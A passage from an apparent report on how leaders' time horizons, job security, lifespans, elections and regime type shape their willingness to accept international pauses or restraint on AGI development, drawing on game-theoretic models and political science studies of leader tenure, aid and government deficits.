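Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the shared cost is below 12, both countries race even though both would do better if neither did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is above 12, each would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, but they could still race if that trust failed.

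If a leader makes the decision, and the prizes and the catastrophe come at the same time, the leader's weight multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Secure and insecure leaders would then make the same choice. The three-part price gives the same answer when *N* is zero, because the horizon then changes how much a leader would pay or demand, but not whether they want payment.

Horizons matter more when the game lasts longer. In the report's second model, the countries choose again every round and earn interim returns until AGI arrives. Each can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate in every later round if the other does so once. A leader who expects to be out of office by then has less reason to care about those rounds, and so less to fear from the threat. A short horizon could therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even where it lowered the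 price of getting the leader to sign.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) examines whether countries would cheat on a pause. In the baseline example, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and they split control equally unless one breaks out ahead. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause that both sides keep is therefore worth 2.5 to each, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2 to the country that advances. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so these numbers are useful for little beyond showing how the parts of the model fit together.

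Gan leaves discounting out of the main game. Suppose the outcome comes in five years and the costs fall today. Before costs, successful cheating is worth 1.3 more than keeping the agreement. The secure leader values that gain at 0.87 today and the insecure leader at 0.41. Cheating costs 0.6 more, so the secure leader would be tempted to cheat, while the insecure leader would keep the agreement even without monitoring. But if private companies pay the 0.6, both would be tempted.

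The difference between forests and oil appears here too. A short horizon makes restraint easier when the leader has to pay for the race, but not when investors pay.

Who pays also affects whether countries would agree to inspections. In Gan's model, each country will spend on monitoring only up to what it gains from a mutual pause. That gain is 1.5, of which 0.6 is saved development costs. At the baseline values, an agreement can work as long as the country that is behind would need at least 6.9 months of secret work to catch up. If governments didn't count the saving because the money wasn't theirs, the minimum would rise to about 27 months. The country that is behind needs only 12 months at the start of the pause, so voluntary cooperation would then be impossible from the outset.

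Even with the saving, the agreement doesn't last long, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and makes secret work faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in under six months. Gan finds that cooperation can't be sustained beyond about 19 months unless monitoring gets cheaper or the two sides add commitments such as joint safety research, whereas Plan A's pause lasts five years. A president who signed such an agreement early in a term could easily still be in office when it began to fail, and would have to weigh that failure against the benefits.

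### Leaders have lifespans too

A leader could also have a personal stake in AGI unrelated to holding office. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition: ageing, which superintelligence might cure.

In the simplest version, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so on this measure a person should accept any risk of extinction below 97%. Someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 99.3%.

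People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, but some will die while they wait, and the old are much more likely to. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about nine years for someone who expects to live another 40 years, and about four months for someone who expects to live another ten.

Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so both are closer to the second case. A person with a constant yearly risk of death and a life expectancy of ten years has a 37% chance of living through Plan A's ten-year delay. For this reason, Xi could be very secure in office and still see a long pause as a large sacrifice, and observers couldn't tell this from his political prospects.

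In Bostrom's models, impatience can make the preferred launch date earlier or later. If superintelligence only makes lives longer, a higher discount rate favours waiting, because the extra centuries count for less while the risk of dying now counts almost in full. If it also makes life much better, impatience can favour launching sooner, because every year of delay postpones the improvement.

I doubt many leaders would make this calculation explicitly, but hoping to live longer could still affect their judgement. The argument depends on superintelligence curing ageing soon after it arrives, and it counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person might prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

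Bostrom's rough practical suggestion is to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. A leader who accepted this would ask little in return for pausing a few months then, when safety researchers could study the finished system. They would want a great deal for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which could last decades.

### When AGI would keep the leader in power

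The prices so far leave out how AGI might help a ruler stay in office. A ruler could use it to watch opponents more closely than any secret police could, and to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An elected president at the end of a final term would have to break the constitution to benefit this way, but a ruler without term limits would not.

Suppose being in office is worth 10 a year to a leader, and AGI in five years would cut the insecure leader's annual risk of losing office from 20% to 5%. The value of holding office would then rise from 43 to 125. That increase is worth about 26 today, after allowing for the chance that the leader is gone before AGI arrives, so it raises the insecure leader's price from 23 to 49. The secure leader's risk is already 5%, so they gain nothing and their price stays at 37. The insecure leader is now more expensive.

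That result depends on AGI doing little for a leader who is already secure. If AGI could cut any leader's hazard to 1%, the secure leader's price would rise by 84 and the insecure leader's by 65. The secure leader would gain more because they are more likely to be in office when AGI arrives.

AGI could also make a ruler less safe. It might put millions of people out of work, or give generals or a company the means to seize power. A ruler whose country is behind in the race also worries that the winner might use AGI to remove them. All these fears lower the price of restraint, and the last could make the other side's restraint the most valuable part of the deal.

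How much a leader would want in return for restraint depends heavily on what the agreement covers. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption could push AI work into the military and raise the risk of a coup or an extreme concentration of power. A ruler who mainly wants AI for control at home might sign that kind of pause in return for very little, because it would leave them the systems they care about. They would want far more to accept a ban that covered the army and the secret police.

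## Do democracies and autocracies discount distant payoffs differently?

On average, autocrats stay in office longer than elected leaders, so the survival formula gives them a lower discount rate. But some autocrats are far less secure than most elected presidents, and elected leaders answer to parties and voters who will still be around after those leaders leave office. An autocrat's security in office is a better guide to their patience than the type of regime. An elected leader's patience also depends on whether they can run again.

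### How long leaders last

*Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It records the person who actually held power, even if someone else held the formal office. Rafael Trujillo, for example, counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, although he had formally given up the presidency.

Leaders lasted 1,523 days in office on average, a little over four years, but the median was two years. One in twenty lasted less than three weeks, and one in twenty lasted more than 16 years.

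A single constant hazard can't produce those figures. A mean of 4.2 years implies a hazard of about 24% a year, so half of all leaders would be gone after 2.9 years and one in twenty would last beyond 12.5. In the data, more leaders leave early and more last a very long time than this predicts. This could be because leaders become safer the longer they stay or because some are much safer than others from the start, and there is good evidence for both.

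The 2012 blog post *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* combined Archigos with a dataset on political institutions to compare how long leaders stayed in office depending on how they were chosen. Leaders chosen in competitive elections had a half-life of about two years, meaning that half had lost office by then. Absolute monarchs had a half-life of about twelve years, and leaders picked by a small elite, as in communist one-party states, fell in between. The figure for elected leaders includes many prime ministers whose coalitions collapsed within months, so it greatly overstates the risk of losing office for a president with a fixed term.

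Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, tried to separate the effect of regime type from other influences, such as economic growth, domestic conflict and region. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a leader's hazard of losing office. Authoritarian leaders had 0.59 times the hazard of democratic ones. If an elected leader's hazard was 25% a year, a comparable autocrat's would be about 15%. With pure time preference at 3% and no legacy weight, the elected leader would give a benefit ten years away a weight of 0.06, and the autocrat a weight of 0.17.

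Rulers of hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, were no safer than elected leaders. Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) found that these semi-democracies are also less stable as regimes, and that their tendency to emerge in turbulent times doesn't fully explain the instability. A ruler who rigs elections but still has to hold them may therefore have no more reason to be patient than a democratic leader.

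Autocrats can also change their own odds of staying in power. Maboudi and colleagues found that leaders who removed constitutional term limits had a hazard of losing power more than 40% lower than that of otherwise similar leaders. That probably overstates the effect, because a leader overthrown after three weeks never has time to amend the constitution. The analysis uses one record per leader rather than one for each year in office, so it's hard to tell whether removing the limits kept leaders in power or whether leaders who stayed in power had more time to remove them.

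The risk also falls as an autocrat's rule goes on. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) calculated that between 1948 and 1982 an autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in the first year of rule, 20% in the second, and less than 10% in most years after the sixth.

They explain this as a coordination problem. Each officer obeys the ruler if he expects the other officers to obey. Under a new ruler, nobody knows whether the others will. After several years of obedience, everyone assumes that it will continue, which makes a coup very dangerous for anyone who tries one. How a ruler took power also matters. In Archigos, leaders who came to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly.

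### Estimating how long a leader expects to last

Discounting depends on how long leaders expect to stay in office, and no dataset records that. Researchers could use how long each leader actually stayed, but this can be badly misleading. Park Chung-hee had ruled South Korea for 18 years when his intelligence chief shot and killed him in October 1979. By this measure he had about a month left in September 1979, but he was hardly planning as if he would be gone so soon.

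Using actual tenure also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. If rulers who stay longer have faster-growing economies, they may have invested because they expected to stay, or they may have stayed because the economy grew. The second explanation is plausible, since Maboudi and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of growth was associated with about a 4% lower hazard of losing office.

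Clague and colleagues instead measure a ruler's horizon by the time already served. They take the logarithm of that time because the risk of a coup falls quickly at first and then levels off. This gives the first three years much more weight than the three years after the tenth. The measure works poorly for old rulers, who have served a long time but may not have long to live. They reply that natural death limits a ruler's horizon less than one might expect, because even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five more years.

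Another method is to fit a statistical model to past leaders and use it to predict each leader's risk of losing office from what observers knew at the time, such as the state of the economy and how the leader came to power. Goemans and colleagues suggest using Archigos in this way. The prediction avoids hindsight, but it leaves out what only the leader knows, such as a cancer diagnosis or doubts about the palace guard. A government guessing what another leader would accept in return for AI restraint would also lack this information.

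### The case for the patient autocrat

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) gives the best-known argument that secure autocrats look ahead. Olson compares a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and takes a regular share as tax. The roving bandit takes everything, so the villagers have no reason to produce more. The stationary bandit leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, and protects them from other bandits, because he will collect his share again next year.

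Olson calls the ruler's stake in the whole economy an encompassing interest. It lasts only as long as the ruler expects to stay in power. An autocrat who expects a short reign gains more by seizing an asset than by taxing it if the asset is worth more than the tax it would yield during that reign.

The survival formula gives the same result. Suppose a factory pays 4 a year in tax and would fetch 30 if the ruler seized and sold it. The secure leader from the earlier examples, with an effective discount rate of 8%, values the tax at 4/0.08 = 50 and leaves the factory alone. The insecure leader, at 23%, values it at 17 and takes the factory. With pure time preference at 3%, seizing the factory is worth more than taxing it once the risk of losing power exceeds about 10% a year, which means the leader expects less than about ten more years in office. Seizing one factory would also frighten other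 owners, which gives the secure leader another reason not to do it.

If Olson's theory extends to AI, a secure autocrat would have a similar stake in AGI, because it could enlarge the tax base or, in a catastrophe, destroy it.

A secure autocrat could discount the future very little and still underinvest in AI safety, because an autocrat's interests can still differ from the country's. In Olson's example, a ruler who takes a third of national income stops spending on public goods once the last dollar spent adds three dollars to that income, because the ruler gets only one of them back. By the same reasoning, this ruler would spend a dollar on preventing an AI disaster only if it saved the country at least three. A democratic majority controls taxes and also earns wages and profits, so Olson expects it to have a broader interest in the economy than an autocrat does.

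Clague, Olson and colleagues tested the theory on property rights. The longer an autocrat had been in power, the more secure property and contracts were, and they concluded that reverse causation could not explain the pattern. In democracies, these rights were strongly related to the age of the democratic system. The theory does not easily explain rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for 32 years and ruined it. A ruler might protect investors to collect more tax later, but independent courts and a rich business class can threaten the ruler's hold on power. Some rulers would rather stay in charge of a poor country than take that risk.

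Monarchs seem to fit the theory best. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies, and finds that monarchies protect property relatively well, even when democracies are included. It argues that this is because a king expects his family to inherit and courtiers know who will be in favour after him. In the terms used here, a king with a secure heir has a high legacy weight as well as a low hazard.

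Comparing the same ruler at different times would give better evidence on patience. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2022) do this in *No Country for Old Men*, using dictators from 116 countries. Their model predicts that growth will fall as age or political risk shortens a dictator's horizon, and the data support this. The comparison removes the effect of fixed differences between dictators, such as greed or talent. It can't rule out that growth falls because old dictators grow tired or surround themselves with flatterers.

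#### Aid to dictators

Foreign aid offers another test, because a ruler can either invest it or spend it on staying in power. Wright (2008), in *To invest or insure?*, studied dictatorships in 71 developing countries between 1961 and 2001. He argued that dictators with long horizons would put aid into public goods, while those with short horizons would spend it on repression, payoffs to opponents and private savings in case they lost power. Aid was associated with faster growth when dictators had long horizons and slower growth when they had short ones.

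Kilby and Kline (2012), in *To Invest or Insure?*, re-ran the analysis and found that the positive effect of aid on growth under dictators with long horizons depended on two observations for Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under these dictators, but it still reduced growth under those with short horizons.

The distinction between secure and insecure dictators therefore holds only in part. Insecure dictators seem to use aid badly, but secure ones don't reliably use it well. For AI restraint, this suggests that paying an insecure dictator could leave the country worse off even if the payment bought the dictator's agreement. The result gives no reason to expect a secure dictator to invest the payment in the country's future.

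### Why democracies can outlast their leaders' horizons

Most democracies build railways, fund basic research and pay pensions to people who have decades left to live. They do many of these things badly, but a discount rate of 38% a year, which a two-year half-life would imply, can't explain why they do them at all. If elected leaders cared only about benefits that arrived while they were in office, most democracies would hardly plan beyond the next few years.

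The democratic system lasts much longer than the person in charge of it. In *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes*, periods of competitive elections had a half-life of about 17 years, compared with two for the leaders they produced. These are the constant hazards that would give such half-lives, and the weights they imply with pure time preference at 3%:

| What has to survive | Half-life | Hazard | Weight on a benefit in 10 years |
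|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 2 years | 35% | 0.02 |
| Absolute monarch | 12 years | 6% | 0.42 |
| Democracy | 17 years | 4% | 0.49 |
| Non-democratic rule | 23 years | 3% | 0.55 |

Democracies look far more impatient than monarchies if we measure patience by how long leaders stay in office, but democracies and autocracies look almost the same if we measure it by how long the political system lasts. The right measure depends on how much influence parties, legislatures and voters have over the leader. A party that hopes to govern again in ten years has a reason to protect its reputation, and it can put pressure on a president who doesn't care about that reputation.

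A follow-up paper, *Democracy, Autocracy and the Institutions Supportive of Economic Growth* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1997), argues that property rights in democracies depend on how long people expect democracy to last, not on how long they expect a particular leader to stay in office. Courts protect owners from every government, including one that will leave office within a year. An AI agreement would get this kind of protection only if it became part of domestic law, which is harder than getting a president to sign it.

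Autocracies can outlast their leaders too, especially when they have a strong ruling party. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a dataset of autocratic regimes partly because other researchers were using leadership changes as a stand-in for regime changes. Since the Second World War, fewer than half of leadership changes in autocracies have brought down the regime.

But individual leaders do seem to matter more in autocracies. The economists Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office, since the timing of a death usually has little to do with the economy. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) reports that growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. So a leader's personal horizon is probably a better guide to policy in an autocracy than in a democracy.

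Millemaci and colleagues also compare governments directly on what they call long-term benevolence, for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Their measure combines six expert ratings. Three cover how equal access to education is, how equal access to health care is, and whether spending goes to public goods. The other three cover how seriously politicians justify their policies and answer objections. After controls, democracies scored at least 0.85 standard deviations higher in every decade. Of the 20 highest scores for the 2010s, 19 belonged to democracies and one to Singapore.

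These scores measure concern for citizens at least as much as patience. A dictator who planned fifty years ahead for his own dynasty would score badly. Half of the ratings also cover public argument, which democracies encourage for other reasons. The study is good evidence against the idea that autocrats commonly govern for their citizens' long-term benefit, but much weaker evidence about how autocrats discount benefits to themselves, which would matter more in a bargain over AI.

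Growth followed a different pattern, varying almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies. Some autocracies with very low scores grew quickly. Turkmenistan's economy grew by 6.3% a year in the 2010s, while top-scoring Norway's grew by 0.4%. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably comes from regimes pursuing their own interests. A regime with that motive could also want AGI very much.

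Democracies tend to join more environmental agreements than autocracies do, and those agreements often require sacrifices now for benefits decades away. But this is limited evidence of patience, because a government gives up little by signing an agreement that requires little or that its legislature never ratifies. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 and never ratified it. An AI agreement with inspections and a cap on training would be a much harder test of patience than most treaties.

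Facing an election can make a leader easier or harder to bargain with. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government might lose an election before the final terms are settled. In the model, the threat of losing can help the two sides reach an agreement or cause the talks to fail, depending on how the interests of governments and voters conflict.

### When voters can punish a leader

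Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, model leaders who have to win re-election and leaders who stay in power forever. Those facing re-election can find it easier to cooperate, because they have something to lose by cheating. In the survival formula, by contrast, an election is a risk that makes leaders impatient.

*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) applies the idea to war. In the model, two countries decide each period whether to attack. A country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gains immediately, but the two are then at war in every later period. Leaders care about these outcomes whether or not they are in office, and they also value holding office for its own sake.

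Suppose peace is worth 3 a period, a surprise attack is worth 5, and war is worth 1. Attacking gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period. An autocrat who is certain to stay in power keeps the peace if the discount factor δ, the value today of 1 in the next period, satisfies

2 ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ)

This requires δ to be at least 0.5.

Now suppose that holding office is worth 4 a period, and that voters always re-elect a leader who keeps the peace and always remove one who attacks. Attacking now costs an elected leader 6 in every later period, because they lose the office as well as the peace. They keep the peace if

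2 ≤ 6δ / (1 − δ)

and for this δ needs to be only 0.25. If each period is a four-year term, the autocrat keeps the peace with a yearly discount rate of up to about 17%, and the elected leader with one of up to about 35%. An elected leader can be much less patient than an autocrat and still keep an agreement.

Real voters are less reliable. If they re-elected peaceful leaders 60% of the time and aggressive ones 20% of the time, the elected leader would need a δ of about 0.37, still lower than the autocrat's 0.5.

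A president in a final term cannot run for re-election, so the condition is the same as for the autocrat. A president in the first of two terms is an intermediate case, because the threat of removal still influences them but only one more term is at stake.

Data on conflict follow this pattern. From 1816 to 2001, two democracies without term limits had a 0.16% chance of a military dispute in a given year, compared with 0.57% for two autocracies. The chance was 0.24% with a leader in the first of two terms. It was 0.53% if at least one of the two democratic leaders was in a final term, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for autocracies. Conconi and colleagues built their model to explain this pattern, so the fit isn't an independent test of the model.

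The model assumes that leaders care as much about war and peace after leaving office as before. Their legacy weight is 1 for everything except the pleasure of holding office. If it were zero, a president in a final term would ignore all the later harm from an attack and always attack. The model therefore shows how elections can restrain impatient leaders, but only by leaving out part of the impatience that the survival formula describes.

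It also needs voters who want peace and notice when a leader breaks it. Those conditions may not hold for AI. If most voters wanted to win the race, the threat of removal would push a president to abandon restraint, and voters couldn't punish a president for a secret training run. Conconi and Sahuguet find that when voters judge leaders mainly on recent results, leaders may collude to help each other get re-elected, and term limits can make cooperation easier.

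An agreement between the United States and China would involve one elected leader and one autocrat. In the model, peace between them is as hard to sustain as peace between two autocracies, because it fails if either side wants to attack, and the autocrat has less to lose. Trump is in his final term, so he faces the same condition as Xi. A president who signed the 2029 deal described in Plan A could run again in 2032, but this would make only the American side more reliable. The agreement would still depend on whether the Chinese leader was patient enough to keep it without the threat of losing an election.

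### Does China plan for the long term?

China's government publishes five-year plans and has set national goals for 2035 and for 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. A government can announce a goal for 2049 without giving up anything today, so these plans and goals don't prove that China's government thinks further ahead than elected ones do, although admirers and rivals often take them as proof. A better test is whether decision-makers give up something now for benefits they may not be around to enjoy.

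China's decades of heavy investment in railways, power grids and factories don't necessarily show patience. An impatient government might have made many of the same investments, because the growth also kept the Communist Party popular and officials employed in the short term. Planning for the distant future can also turn out badly. The one-child policy, introduced in 1980 with long-term goals in mind, left the country with a shrinking workforce. The government kept it until 2015, long after births had fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

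Local officials carry out much of the investment, but their horizons are shorter than those of the plans. They usually spend only a few years in a post, and promotion has long depended partly on the growth they show by the end of it. This gives them a reason to borrow for projects that look good quickly and leave the repayments to a successor. Local governments ran up so much debt outside their official budgets that in 2024 the national government approved a large programme to refinance it.

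Such an official discounts future payoffs like the insecure leader who gives no weight to legacy, even though the regime is very secure. The official would have more incentive to open a data centre this year than to enforce AI limits whose benefits come later. Beijing could overrule local governments, as it has on other matters, but it would have to watch them closely.

The time horizon of China's leaders used to depend more on the party than on one person. Under Deng Xiaoping, a new constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. Maboudi and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Milan Svolik, credit the limit with making power-sharing among the elite more credible and the regime more stable. Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi in 2012. Both Jiang and Hu had fairly predictable exits, but senior officials could expect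 the party to carry on much as before.

A strong party can also lengthen the time horizons of people below the leader. Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, argue that an institutionalised ruling party promotes investment because its members can act together against a ruler who tries to take their property. Members can then invest in projects that take years to pay off.

China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi has named no heir. This probably lengthened Xi's own horizon, but it also made the years after him harder to predict. The purges give officials less reason to assume that they or their allies will still be in place. The change moved China towards a system in which Xi's durability matters more than the party's.

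China may therefore be quite patient about benefits that arrive by the early 2030s, when Xi could easily still be in office. There is much less reason to expect it to wait for a payment in 2049, because Xi will almost certainly have left office by then and nobody knows who will be in charge.

### Regime type or security in office?

The risk of losing office differs more among autocrats than it does, on average, between autocrats and elected leaders. An authoritarian leader's hazard of losing office is about 0.6 times that of an elected one. An autocrat past the sixth year in power typically faces less than a third of the coup attempts that a new autocrat does. These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because coup attempts are only one way to lose office and most fail to remove the ruler. Still, a negotiator would learn more from an autocrat's years in power and plans for succession than from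 knowing that the regime is an autocracy.

For an elected leader, the risk of losing office is a less reliable guide. A president in the middle of a final term is very unlikely to be removed, yet final-term presidents have been about as prone to conflict as autocrats. The negotiator would also want to know whether the leader can run again, whether voters support the agreement, and whether the leader's party expects to be in power when the benefits arrive.

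Suppose the United Arab Emirates and France, which are both trying to catch up in frontier AI, were each offered a share in AI profits that would start paying out in 2032. The Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, is 65 and has made his son crown prince of Abu Dhabi, so he has good reason to value the offer. Emmanuel Macron can't stand in France's 2027 election, so he would value it only for the sake of his country, his allies or his reputation. But a general who had seized power last month would probably value it less than either of them, even though he would be as much an autocrat as the Emirati president.

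## Do elections and personal impatience add a bias toward the present?

Elections can lead a government to put off a sacrifice that it sincerely wants a later government to make. Economists call this present bias, and it differs from the steady discounting in the survival formula. An impatient leader who discounts steadily may refuse restraint, but has no reason to change their mind just because time has passed. A present-biased leader may agree to restraint that starts in five years and try to postpone it when the five years are up. There is decent evidence that elections push governments towards quick benefits, but very little on whether politicians are present-biased by temperament.

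### Impatience and present bias

Suppose a leader must choose between 100 now and 130 in a year, and also between 100 in five years and 130 in six.

A leader with a steady effective discount rate of 30% takes the earlier sum both times. In the first choice, the 130 is worth 96 today (130 × e^(−0.3)). In the second, the earlier sum is worth 22.3 and the later one 21.5. Both values are much smaller than in the first choice, but their ratio is the same.

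Suppose a leader has a yearly discount factor of 0.97 and also multiplies all future payoffs by β = 0.75. Offered 100 now or 130 in a year, this leader takes the 100, because the 130 is worth only 0.75 × 0.97 × 130 ≈ 95 to them today. Offered 100 in five years or 130 in six, they plan to wait for the 130, because it is worth 81 today and the 100 is worth 64. But when year five arrives, the 100 is available immediately, so they take it instead.

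For AI, the 100 stands for what a country loses in its first year of restraint, and the 130 for what it gains in safety and payments a year later. The steadily impatient leader refuses restraint whether it would start today or in year five. The present-biased leader refuses to start today and agrees in good faith to start in year five, but tries to get out of the agreement when that year arrives.

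Both leaders would reject immediate restraint, so offering it wouldn't help a negotiator tell them apart. Offering a later start would, but the leader who accepted would be the one likely to back out.

### How taking turns in power creates the bias

Harstad (2024) shows in *The Politics of Global Public Goods* that present bias, which psychologists usually study as a trait of individuals, can arise because parties take turns in office, even when each politician is perfectly consistent over time.

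A party in power can direct public money to projects it likes. Suppose a dollar of public spending is worth 1 to the party when its rivals are in office, and 1 + Δ when it is in office. The extra value Δ is large when the parties disagree sharply about how to spend money. Let *p* be the chance that the party now in power will hold power in any given later period.

An investment in the future, such as cutting emissions, uses up a dollar that the government could have spent on those projects. The party is certainly in power today, so giving up the dollar costs it 1 + Δ. In a later period, it might or might not be in power, so the expected cost is

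*p*(1 + Δ) + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 + *p*Δ

Dividing the later cost by the cost today gives the bias:

β = (1 + *p*Δ) / (1 + Δ)

If money is worth twice as much to a party in power as out of it (Δ = 1) and the party's chance of holding power later is 0.5, β is 0.75. If the chance is 0.9, β is 0.95. A party that is certain to stay in power, or that doesn't mind who spends the money, has a β of 1 and no bias toward the present.

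| Extra value of money while in power (Δ) | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

For example, suppose that investing a dollar brings benefits worth 1.80 a year later, whoever is then in office. With a discount factor of 0.97, those benefits are worth 1.75 at the time of the investment. When Δ is 1 and *p* is 0.5, today's government would have to give up spending worth 2, so it doesn't invest. It would like the next government to invest, because it expects the spending given up then to be worth only 1.5 to it. But the next government, whichever party runs it, would also have to give up spending worth 2, so it leaves the investment to the government after that.

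A party that is more likely to keep power is more consistent over time but no more willing to invest now. Today's cost is 1 + Δ whatever the value of *p*, so the chance of keeping power affects only what the party wants later governments to do. With *p* at 0.9, the expected later cost is 1.9, which is also more than 1.75, so the party doesn't want anyone to invest, now or later.

In the survival formula, a leader who loses office never comes back, so the chance of being in office keeps falling and the discount grows with every year of delay. In Harstad's model, a party that loses can win again. Its chance of holding power is the same in year two as in year twenty, so political turnover discounts every future year by the same factor. Real democracies combine both patterns, since presidents leave for good while their parties often return. A dictator who loses power seldom regains it, so insecurity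 in an autocracy should mostly raise *h*, the hazard of losing office, while in a democracy with strong parties some of it would lower β.

In the model, *p* is constant, which is a simplification. A governing party is usually more likely to be in power next year than in ten years. Harstad notes that this incumbency advantage still produces inconsistent plans, though a single β can no longer describe them. A party that has just won an election also knows it will hold power for several years, so in a country with fixed terms, "now" is better understood as the rest of the current term.

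Applying the formula to AI is an inference, but the main assumption seems reasonable. A government that accepted restraint would lose tax revenue it could have spent on its own priorities, and it would mind the loss less in a year when its opponents might control the budget. The assumption fits less well if the government wants AI mainly for military strength, which rival parties may value about equally.

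### Borrowing before elections

Harstad's β makes a government underinvest in every year of its term. To explain why governments behave differently as an election approaches, economists usually add voters to their models who see a policy's benefits before they vote and its costs only afterwards. These voters give a leader who wants re-election another reason to favour the present, even if the leader is personally patient.

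Government borrowing is a natural place to look for a bias toward the present, since voters enjoy the spending at once and repay it later. Seiferling (2019), in *Fiscal deficits and executive planning horizons*, studied 79 countries from 1980 to 2012. Nobody can observe how likely a government thinks it is to lose power, so he estimated the probability from past vote swings and the government's lead over the opposition. He compared each country with itself over time, controlling for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates.

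A government certain to lose power ran deficits that were larger by 0.64% to 1.05% of GDP than those of a government certain to stay. Deficits were also about 0.4% of GDP larger in election years, which is more than $100 billion in an economy the size of the United States'.

These results could mean that governments ignore bills that a successor will have to pay, or that they spend to win close elections. Deficits should be largest when defeat is certain under the first explanation, and when the result is in doubt under the second. Seiferling also fitted a curve, on which deficits were largest at a 48% chance of losing. On that curve, a government certain to lose would borrow slightly less than one certain to stay, which contradicts the straight-line estimate. Neither the straight line nor the curve showed a significant effect in a smaller sample of 21 countries that used district results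 to measure electoral risk.

Another of Seiferling's results fits poorly with Harstad's formula, in which a wider gap between the parties makes both of them spend more while they can. Right-wing governments ran deficits about 0.66% of GDP larger when the main opposition was on the left, but left-wing governments ran deficits smaller by about the same amount when it was on the right. This fits an older theory in which a government uses debt to limit what its successor can spend, or avoids debt to leave its successor more room. It suggests that leaders care about what happens after they leave, even if only because they want to obstruct their opponents.

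*Cabinet Durability and Fiscal Discipline*, by Fortunato and Loftis, separates expected time in office from actual time in office more cleanly. It covers 15 European democracies, where a cabinet can fall at almost any moment, and predicts how long each cabinet could expect to last. Spending rose as that expected time ran out, regardless of how long the cabinet actually lasted. Cabinets that lasted longer than predicted then ran larger deficits, seemingly because they had planned their spending for a shorter time in office.

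The timing also depends on how long a party has governed. Johnson (2025) argues in *The Fiscal Politics of Turnover and Tenure* that governments in their first term consider cutting deficits to build a reputation for their party, while those in later terms leave the budget balance alone or borrow more to keep their support. If the same is true of AI, a newly elected party might be the most willing to accept an early sacrifice.

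### Logging, fires and what voters notice

Politicians can also use forests to hand out benefits before an election, since most of the losses from clearing them come later or fall on people elsewhere.

*The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) used satellite data to track deforestation in Indonesia and found that illegal logging increased sharply in the years leading up to local elections. The abstract of the later published version focuses on other findings and doesn't mention the election cycle, so relying heavily on this result alone would be unwise.

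Sanford (2018), in *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods*, looked for the same pattern worldwide by matching satellite records of forest cover to more than 500 national elections between 1975 and 2005. Competitive elections were associated with more deforestation. Sanford attributes this to politicians in close races letting voters use forests for timber and small farms in exchange for support. Bohmelt and Bernauer (2025), in *New evidence reveals curvilinear relationship between levels of democracy and deforestation*, note that Sanford concentrates on partial democracies and countries that are becoming democratic. The result may therefore be weak evidence about the United States or France, where national politicians have fewer forests to give away and courts and newspapers watch them more closely.

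Other natural resources show a similar pattern in similar countries. Harstad's review cites Klomp and de Haan, who found that in young democracies, income from natural resources rose in election years and governments used the money to raise spending and cut taxes before the vote.

Forest fires in Indonesia followed the opposite pattern, according to Harstad. They declined in election years and increased in the year after, presumably because voters can see and smell a fire. Politicians could expect few voters to notice logging in a remote forest, but they would lose support if smoke filled a city.

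A leader who announced restraint shortly before an election would be asking voters to give up visible benefits of an AI boom, such as jobs and a rising stock market, for a reduction in the risk of catastrophe that they can't see. But if an AI system had just caused a serious accident, such as shutting down a power grid, voters might punish a leader who did nothing about it, and an approaching election would then make restraint more attractive.

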